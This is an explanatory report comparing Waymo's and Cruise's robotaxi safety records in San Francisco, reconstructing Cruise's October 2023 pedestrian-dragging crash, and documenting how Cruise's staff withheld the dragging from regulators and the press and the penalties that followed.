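# Waymo and Cruise: their safety records, Cruise's 2023 collapse and its lessons

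## The two companies and their regulators before October 2023

Waymo and Cruise were the two companies that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Cruise belonged to General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept growing. It reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and had roughly 4,000 cars that October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The common explanation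 for the two outcomes, that Waymo went slowly and Cruise did not, is only partly true of the years before the crash.

### How a robotaxi works and who licenses it

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates with no human driver on board. Companies usually first test their cars with a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take over from the automated system. Only miles driven with nobody at the wheel count as driverless.

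Staff still help driverless cars remotely. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024), which draws on interviews with 11 former Cruise workers, describes a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where hourly staff watched the fleet around the clock and suggested routes to cars that had got stuck. In this arrangement, known as remote assistance, staff see through the car's cameras and advise it but do not drive it continuously. A car that cannot work out how to proceed will generally stop. The industry calls the stable stopped state it seeks a "minimal risk condition", although the stopped car can block traffic behind it.

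Two of the three agencies that oversaw Waymo and Cruise were California state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated cars may use the state's roads, and on which streets, at what hours and speeds, and in what weather. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for money, so a robotaxi company also needs its permission to charge fares. A company must get the DMV's permit first, as the CPUC (2023) explained when it approved both companies' paid service. *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's service, restates the rule that a company automatically loses the CPUC's permission to run a commercial service if the DMV suspends it.

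The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise had asked NHTSA for an exemption for the Origin, a van-like vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

San Francisco had little say over robotaxis. Its officers could ticket one for stopping illegally, but state law gave them no way to cite an automated car for a moving violation. City agencies objected to Waymo's permit in *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023), complaining that violations that would keep a teenager from getting a licence had no apparent consequence for the company.

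### Two rollouts

Waymo began in 2009 as a research project inside Google and took its present name in 2016. After years of work in the suburbs of Phoenix, it opened paid driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

Kyle Vogt, who had co-founded the video platform Twitch, started Cruise, the younger of the two companies, in 2013. GM bought a majority in March 2016, when Cruise had about 40 engineers, and later put its own president, Dan Ammann, in charge of Cruise as chief executive. Ammann wanted to take Cruise public or spin it off, but GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, saw it as central to GM's future and fired him in December 2021, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025). Vogt took over, and within two months of Ammann's departure Cruise was putting its cars on the road in San Francisco.

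On 28 February 2022, the CPUC (2022) let both companies charge fares, but only with a safety driver in the car. In June, under *Resolution TL-19137*, it gave Cruise the state's first permit for paid driverless rides. The CPUC's announcement said Cruise could use 30 cars on select streets, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain or fog. Mathews says Cruise first charged for these rides in February 2022, which cannot be right for rides without a driver.

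Cruise then expanded faster. It had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022 and about 300 by August 2023. It also launched in Phoenix and Austin in 2022, going from nothing to live service in 90 days, and announced expansions to Houston, Dallas, Miami and Nashville. Parker and colleagues report an internal target of ten cities by the end of 2023.

Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready for this. One told Mathews they were not. Another said Cruise had simulated billions of miles before the launch and that in 2022 even small problems led it to shrink or halt the fleet. More damagingly, one person said that in 2023 Cruise was chasing $150 million in annual revenue and Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". These people spoke after the crash, and Vogt declined to comment. Their accounts don't cover how Waymo made the same decisions.

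The comparison below covers the two services in San Francisco just before the CPUC's vote in August 2023. The companies gave their fleet sizes and counts of stalled cars at a CPUC hearing on 7 August, which Axios covered in *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The service areas come from BNN Bloomberg (2023), and Cruise's proposed speed comes from *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC's approval of Cruise.

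| San Francisco, early August 2023 | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides | None | Part of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Free rides for the public | City except the northeast | Almost the whole city |
| Cars | 250, about 100 on the road at a time | 300 by night, 100 by day |
| Top speed in the pending application | 65 mph | 35 mph |
| Stalled cars retrieved in 2023 | 58 (to 30 June) | 177 (to 18 July) |

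### Was Waymo slower?

Waymo began carrying the public without a driver about 16 months before Cruise did, but it expanded more slowly. It stayed for years in one metropolitan area with wide roads and good weather, and in San Francisco it kept its public service out of the northeast, which includes much of the dense downtown. At the August hearing its representative promised to grow "in a very measured way", while Vogt had told GM's investors two weeks earlier that the city could absorb "several thousand" Cruise cars, as Mission Local (2023) reported. The companies differed less in the number of cars on the street than their reputations suggest. Each had about 100 out by day, and Cruise had more only at night, when there was less traffic to obstruct.

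The companies' roles were nearly reversed at the CPUC. Cruise had started with a limited paid service of 30 cars at night, and in December 2022 it applied to extend the service to the whole city at all hours. Waymo had applied four days earlier, without first running a limited paid service, to cover all of San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, day and night, in rain and fog, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. San Francisco asked the CPUC to make both companies expand in steps. Cruise replied that its limited start showed it was already doing so, and Waymo replied that Cruise's limited start was irrelevant to Waymo's own application.

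Waymo in effect promised to use a broad permit sparingly. The city objected that only the company would then control the pace of expansion.

Waymo worked more visibly with the emergency services than Cruise did. It told the hearing that it had trained over 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters, with an outreach team of retired police and federal agents. Cruise also offered training sessions and a video. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, speaking for the city, told the CPUC that neither company's training addressed the problems their crews were having.

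### The CPUC's decision of 10 August 2023

The CPUC approved both applications on the same day, by three votes to one, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The approvals let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. The CPUC credited each company with "a good safety record". For Waymo, it relied on crash reports to NHTSA, which included no injury collisions in California involving a car without a safety driver. For Cruise, it cited five collisions under the paid permit, none with injuries.

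The CPUC's rules, which dated from 2020, set no threshold for driving performance, so its decision was not a finding that Waymo and Cruise were equally safe. Staff checked that each application was complete and that each company's Passenger Safety Plan, which covered matters such as pickups, emergencies and complaints, was reasonable. They deferred to the DMV on whether the cars could drive safely. They treated the city's incident reports as anecdotes and rejected its attempt at an injury rate, which for Waymo rested on two collisions in 1.9 million miles. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers. Mission Local reported that Reynolds had been Cruise's managing counsel from 2019 to 2021 and had no intention of recusing himself.

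On 16 August three city agencies asked the CPUC to put both approvals on hold, Waymo's as well as Cruise's.

### Stalled cars and fire engines

By then the city had collected almost 600 reports of incidents with driverless cars since June 2022, most of them from residents, city workers and social media. The early reports were mainly about Cruise. Emergency calls in the last seven months of 2022 revealed 92 unplanned stops, the "large majority" by Cruise cars. Waymo's share of incidents grew in 2023. Tumlin and colleagues counted 19 incidents for Cruise and 5 for Waymo in January, and 57 for Cruise and 30 for Waymo in April.

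None of these figures are rates. Nobody outside the companies knew how many incidents went unreported, and the city said it could not compare the companies' overall performance. The retrievals in the table above are better evidence because the companies counted them themselves. Cruise had about nine every ten days and Waymo had three, so Cruise placed a greater burden on the streets. Without the miles each fleet drove, however, these counts do not show that one company's car was more likely to stall on a given trip.

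The most serious complaints came from the fire department and concerned both companies. By 8 August the department had written 55 reports of interference. Of the fifteen that Mission Local singled out, eight were about Cruise cars and six about Waymo's. In January a Cruise car kept moving toward firefighters and their hoses until a firefighter smashed its window. In March two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and continued uphill with fallen overhead wires caught on their roofs. The same day, a Waymo car turned in front of a fire engine that had its siren on and blocked it for about a minute.

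In June, Waymo cars blocked the same fire engine inside its Powell Street station twice in three days. The second time, firefighters reached a Waymo employee remotely but still waited more than eight minutes for the car to move. The fire department saw this as the problem with remote assistance. A human driver blocking a station can respond to a shout, but the crew had to find someone to talk to, who then had to get the car to respond. On 5 August, two days before the hearing, a Waymo car parked between a fire engine and a burning car, and the crew had to walk their charged hose around it.

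Waymo cars also drove into a construction site, stopping just short of an open trench with city employees in it, and used a lane reserved for transit. Neither Waymo nor Cruise disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or got in the way of emergency crews, and both claimed confidentiality for parts of their quarterly reports to the CPUC. In September, Bay Area lawmakers pressed both companies for safety data, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023). Cruise replied that it followed its regulators' reporting requirements.

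A crash a week after the vote did set Cruise apart. Shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck at Turk and Polk streets in the Tenderloin. The truck was heading to an emergency with its lights and siren on. The car's one passenger left by ambulance with what Cruise believed were minor injuries. Cruise said the car had detected the truck and started to brake but could not avoid it, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

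The DMV, which was investigating this and other "concerning incidents", asked Cruise to cut its fleet by half. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, Transport Topics reported in *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. The DMV also warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). It did not ask Waymo to cut its fleet. If Waymo's numbers had not changed since the hearing, it now had about twice as many cars on the streets by day as Cruise.

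## How the crash of 2 October 2023 happened

Cruise was still running a reduced fleet on 2 October 2023. At about 9:29 p.m., one of its cars, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market streets in downtown San Francisco. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A pedestrian on the far side walked into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently waving at oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and its driver fled.

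Most of what the public knows about the next few seconds comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Its staff inspected the car, went through its logs frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's engineers. Cruise (2024) released the findings as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated cars, then combined the two documents into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

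Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's text before releasing it. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complained that Cruise hid even the number of cameras on the car, and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The pages on how the software perceived the pedestrian in the last seconds are mostly redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, which makes the findings that hurt Cruise easier to believe.

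### The timeline

The times below, from Exponent and Koopman, count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
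| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves again, dragging her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### What the software missed before the impact

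The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for 30 seconds when she stepped into the road. It sped up the whole time she was in its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. That prediction was right, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into it.

Koopman thinks the acceleration was also inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must slow down "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Whether the car broke this rule is debatable, since it also edged to the right of its lane, possibly to give her space.

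The software then failed to anticipate the first collision. It predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian, and checked whether either would conflict with the Cruise car's own. From 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the two predicted paths were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but Exponent found that the software did not account for this possibility when it planned the car's route. The Cruise car held its speed for about a second after the Nissan struck her, then gently accelerated.

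Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and a lawyer quoted in Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) said that nobody codes these cars to anticipate "a human projectile". Koopman countered in the same article that a reasonable driver who sees something very bad happening on the road slows down as a precaution. To do the same, the software would only have to treat a crash a few feet away as a reason for caution, without predicting where a person will land.

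The software also lost track of her. She was on the Nissan's hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds, and within a second of the first impact the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her. By then it was also detecting "occupied space" in its lane, so it braked and steered. Cruise had programmed the car to treat an unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, but the software did not connect the object with the woman the Nissan had just hit.

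### Could the car have stopped?

When she landed, the Cruise car was 21.5 feet away and travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. Suppose its brakes could slow it at 0.9 g, which is hard braking and takes off about 29 feet per second every second. Its stopping distance would then be:

27² ÷ (2 × 29) ≈ 12.6 feet

That leaves about 9 feet, which the car would cover in a third of a second. On these assumptions, it could have stopped before reaching her if it had detected her and its brakes had taken effect within that time.

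The real margin was smaller because brakes take time to respond to a command. Allowing for that delay, Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided contact only if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed at that moment, so the software had no time to recognise her first. Because of the delay, the car slowed by only 0.5 mph in the quarter-second between the actual command and the impact. Immediate braking at 0.9 g would have slowed it by about 5 mph.

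Cruise wrote in the blog post announcing the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her" after a hit-and-run driver had launched her into its lane. The police also found the Nissan's driver most at fault. Koopman replies that stopping was physically possible, because a car that braked the instant she entered its lane would have missed her. Exponent's figures support this, but no real system reacts in zero time. Koopman himself had written on his blog *Safe Autonomy* in October 2023 that it was "too late" by the time she landed.

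His shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concedes that a real car may need some time to respond, and argues only that braking even slightly sooner would probably have reduced her injuries. The software took about half a second to command hard braking. Engineers can shorten that delay, but a car that reacts more readily may also brake for obstacles that aren't there. Exponent agreed that earlier braking could have softened the impact but did not calculate by how much.

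The case against "unavoidably" is much stronger if the analysis starts when the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car was then roughly 75 feet from the point where it would run her over, and it needed only about 15 feet to stop. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first. That is hard to reconcile with its own finding that a command two seconds after the first collision would have been soon enough to prevent the second. The visible pages of the report don't explain the discrepancy, though the redacted ones may.

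Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who began to respond only once she had landed could not have stopped in time. A driver responding to the Nissan's collision would have stopped several feet short of her after a 2-second response, but would have hit her after a 3-second one. Exponent's conclusion is therefore defensible, though a fast, attentive driver might have stopped in time. Koopman objects to the comparison with a human driver. He notes that companies promote these cars for their superior sensors and reactions, yet Exponent fell back on the human standard when the car's reactions proved slow.

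### Why the car moved again

The evidence against Cruise's software is clearest for the dragging. After a collision, the software could order an emergency stop and keep the car where it was, or order a pullover maneuver, in which the car would look for a place to stop in the outermost lane. It decided partly by where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the position it had recorded for the object just before contact.

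The car recorded the collision incorrectly. Just before impact, its lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, detected almost nothing of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and treated the frontal collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But Exponent found a second error: Cruise's digital map had mislabelled the edge of that lane. As a result, the software rejected a stopping place that met its own requirement. Koopman calls the map error only a contributor, since map errors are inevitable and a safe design has to tolerate them.

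Cruise intended the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, or stable stopped state, away from moving traffic. Despite the name, as Koopman points out, the industry's definition does not require the risk to be the lowest possible. Pulling over often makes sense when a car has a fault, because another vehicle could rear-end a car stopped in a lane, but only if moving is safe. Here the car had already stopped, and the greatest danger to the woman underneath was that it would start again.

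Koopman suspects that Cruise chose this design partly because of complaints about its cars blocking streets. If so, pressure to fix a frequent but minor problem helped create a rare and much worse one. The visible parts of Exponent's analysis give only one reason for the design, which was to reach a minimal risk condition.

The car requested remote assistance but started the pullover about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for an answer. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian, and they had no opportunity to prevent it.

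The car stopped when it did because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car. Without that fault reading, the car might have kept pulling over for up to 100 feet. It came to rest with a rear tire on her legs. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. Koopman concludes that the car did not need a sensor underneath it to avoid dragging her.

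Exponent's comparison with a human driver did not favor Cruise on this part of the crash. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

### The recall and Koopman's lessons

On 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the remedy as an update to the collision detection software. The company said that with this update the car in the 2 October crash "would have remained stationary". Cruise had already installed the update on test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it on the rest before they drove again.

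A single reconstruction can show that a car had these weaknesses and how they combined, but not how often they would cause harm. Cruise estimated from past driving and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven just over 5 million miles by the time of the crash, so one such event was unsurprising if the true rate was near one per 10 million miles, and quite unlucky if it was near one per 100 million.

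The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision, not with its failure to slow down for the Nissan's crash, the lost tracking or the late braking. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had cars on public roads. The agency found that Cruise's cars had taken avoiding action in all five of their known collisions with pedestrians, but it did not rule on whether they should have acted sooner.

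Koopman calls for much larger changes than the recall made. In his view, a car should not accelerate hard toward a pedestrian just because its software predicts with high confidence that she will move. It should slow down near a crash in another lane, and its software should allow for the possibility that anyone it has recently lost track of is still there. After a collision, the car should stay still until its software or a remote worker has established where everyone is, including anyone under the car. Remote staff should also call the emergency services at once. There is no sign that Cruise's staff did so, and a bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash.

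He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person in the car could have stopped it from moving again, and might have slowed it before the first impact. He draws his most general lesson from the engineers' dismissal of the scenario as unrealistic. Rare events account for much of the serious harm on roads, so developers need to analyze hazards systematically and not rely only on their sense of what is plausible.

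### Would a Waymo car have done better?

There is no known public test of how a Waymo car would have behaved in the same position, and no known statement from Waymo about it. Waymo has the means to run such a test, since it has used reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, to simulate how its car would have fared.

The closest real comparison is a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run out from between stopped vehicles near a school. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, says the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker called 911 and only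 later directed the car to the curb.

Koopman recommends that order of events. But the child got up and walked away, so the crash did not test whether a Waymo car would detect somebody trapped beneath it. After a Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco, the company confirmed to The New York Times that its cars have no sensors in their undercarriage (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025). Waymo also tells passengers that the car may keep driving after a collision to reach a safe place to stop, depending on how severe the collision was (*What to do after a collision*).

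## What Cruise told regulators, the penalties and GM's exit

Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company did not volunteer this in any of that day's briefings. The fullest account of why is a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired the day after California suspended its permits. Cruise released the report in January 2024. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview any regulators, so its account of the meetings relies on the notes and memories of Cruise's side.

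### What Cruise knew by 7 a.m.

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. A remote assistance worker in Arizona later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". Neither observation seems to have reached Cruise's leaders that night. About 200 employees joined a virtual "war room" and focused on rebutting news stories that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan.

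At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the war room's Slack channel that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. The channel had 77 members at the time. A colleague asked if the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so." Dan Luu, who writes about the technology industry, transcribed this exchange and others in notes on the report.

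Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. In between, the full 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, reached the Slack channel. It had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data.

The staff assigned to brief officials decided to play this video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. They expected to have to explain why the car had moved again. In the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called that the "biggest issue".

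### What each audience learned

| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | When Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video that cut out before the dragging | That afternoon |
| DMV | Video, but the two sides dispute which one | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call, without video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video | On screen at the meeting |
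| Press | A 21-second clip without the dragging | Never |

The NHTSA briefing began at 10:30 a.m. Wood played the video two or three times over a poor home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two people recalled that he once paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. An NHTSA official asked if remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said yes. Somebody then remarked that moving the car would be the last thing to do with a person underneath, though witnesses disagree about who said it first. Nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. A Cruise lawyer messaged a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it saw the rest.

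Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later it filed the written report that the Standing General Order requires within a day of a crash. The form is meant to include details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. Fenrick, who did know about it, approved the draft. Cruise repeated the narrative in its ten-day update and said there was nothing new. It first described the dragging in one of these reports on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

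At 8:28 a.m., David Estrada, Cruise's head of government affairs, had emailed the DMV's director about the crash without mentioning the dragging. Wood then shared a video at the DMV's 11:30 briefing. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise staff at the briefing recalled that the DMV saw the full video, while one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip, but it stopped before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, so it fits neither account. A full video that froze partway would fit most of what both sides remember, and Wood apologized for his connection right after the meeting.

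Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, but that this hardly mattered because nobody told the DMV about the dragging. Minutes after the meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that the "bigger concern" was that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car had moved again. No one at Cruise contacted the DMV to explain.

Early that afternoon, Cruise's engineers asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks. The DMV, which had the power to stop them, learned about the dragging from another government agency.

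On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for complete footage. Cruise instead played officials a nine-minute video it had assembled from six cameras. The video left out the low front views, which showed the dragging most clearly. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video the same day. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV representative said Cruise had misled the department, and a highway patrol official later told Cruise that officials felt "punked".

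Jose Alvarado, a government affairs manager at Cruise, phoned a CPUC analyst at about 12:30 p.m. on 3 October and did not mention the dragging. Alvarado says he offered to show the video and the analyst declined. The analyst said in a sworn statement that Alvarado made no such offer, though internal Cruise messages from later that month support Alvarado's account. The CPUC requested the footage on 5 October, and Cruise sent it two weeks later, on the last day allowed. In its written answer, Cruise mentioned the pullover maneuver but not that the pedestrian was under the car.

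City officials learned the most because the connection worked during their meeting. Officials from the transport agency, police and fire department met Cruise at 3:30 p.m. and watched the full video several times. They saw the car move again and asked if the woman was underneath, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of Cruise's four representatives had never seen the video before, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". Cruise had assumed the video would make the second movement obvious, and it did when people could see it properly. An earlier briefing for the mayor's office had the same connection faults as the others.

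Cruise's treatment of the press is the hardest part of its conduct to excuse. At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement, but decided that editing it would damage their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop" on impact, and CNBC and ABC News, among others, repeated this. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked if the car had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise did not reply. Its head of communications held that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith concludes that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The documents support this, since senior communications staff knew the statement was false while their team was still giving it out.

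### The suspension

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, which covered its public service, and its permit to test without a driver. It suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists similar grounds for suspending the testing permit, namely that public safety required an immediate suspension and that an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk.

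Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The DMV set no end date for the suspensions. Before lifting them, it wanted an engineering explanation of the crash and the reason Cruise had not shared complete footage.

The DMV could have acted on the car's behavior alone, but it might not have done so if Cruise had told it everything on 3 October. On the evening of 16 October, three days after the DMV received the full video, one of its officials hinted to Alvarado that the department wanted to settle its questions about the crash before moving on to Cruise's expansion plans. This is Alvarado's account, and the DMV may not have finished its review, but it suggests that Cruise's omission was a major factor in the decision.

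### The penalties

In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days and of misleading the public with a blog post that said the company had "proactively shared information" with regulators (*Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC*, 2023). The rule Cruise allegedly broke does not require intent, so leaving out essential facts is enough to violate it.

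Cruise offered to settle for $75,000. A California Public Utilities Commission judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise agreed. That was the maximum under the daily fine the judge had used, and Claims Journal (2024) reported it as the maximum penalty, but the December ruling had also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offense.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) opposed the settlement as submitted. It argued that neither the Quinn Emanuel report nor the Exponent report was accurate or complete, and that the CPUC should not rely only on reports Cruise had commissioned. The CPUC accepted a modified settlement in June 2024 without ordering an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

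Cruise agreed to pay a larger penalty, $1.5 million, for the incomplete reports under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. For two years it also had to report every 90 days on where its cars drove, which traffic laws they broke, how their software changed and what benchmarks it used to decide if it was safe to expand. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

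In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and settled the criminal charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it while the company meets certain conditions. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and promised to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. If it broke the agreement within three years, prosecutors could take the case to court. They gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible.

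The three penalties total about $2.1 million. SFist reports that Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement. These sums were small for a company of GM's size, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more.

### Did Cruise intend to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its main argument is that Cruise could hardly have expected to hide the dragging from the DMV, since the company gave NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and showed it to city officials. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency objected to the use of Cruise's briefing to the agency as evidence of good faith. By Quinn Emanuel's own account, Cruise's staff discussed the dragging at that briefing only because officials noticed it and asked.

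Ten months later, Cruise accepted a charge that it had given NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. The conflict is limited, because the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California agrees that staff tried to show NHTSA the dragging and sent the video that afternoon. Its charge concerns the written report, and an intent to influence an investigation covers more than an intent to hide a fact altogether. Cruise made its admission in a deal that spared it a trial, so no court tested the evidence.

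The documents contain little sign that Cruise planned that morning to keep the dragging from regulators, and the notes for the NHTSA meeting include an answer about it. The evidence is stronger that some employees realized by midday that regulators had missed the dragging and did not tell them. Interviewees who had heard it secondhand told Quinn Emanuel that one employee had said "we dodged a bullet" with the DMV. The firm argues, correctly, that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier intent to deceive. But Cruise still had reports to file, and two of them omitted the dragging after its lawyers had recognized its importance.

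Another reason for caution, Smith points out, is that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of GM's. It says GM urged Cruise to mention the dragging in the November update, but not who at GM did so, what they knew or when they learned it.

Luu thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones would have been less open than Cruise, though he offers no data for this. He thinks the technology industry's habits clash with those of industries where failures can kill people. A former executive in the self-driving industry told him that companies learn to handle incidents well by dealing with many small ones, and don't learn if they can cover those up until a big one happens.

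### Departures and recommendations

Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left Cruise. Vogt had also left by the time the report came out. On 14 December 2023 the company announced it was laying off 24% of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Vogt and West had disbanded the war room less than a day after the crash, and some of the people who briefed officials did not know about the dragging until they saw the video. The firm recommended:

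- a small crisis team with one person in charge, which stays in place until the crisis is over
- a permanent team of lawyers, engineers, safety staff and others to deal with regulators, reporting to the chief executive
- approval of every crash report by a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or the chief safety officer, with prompt corrections when new facts emerge
- trained investigators to gather the facts quickly, and early contact with the remote staff who had been watching the car

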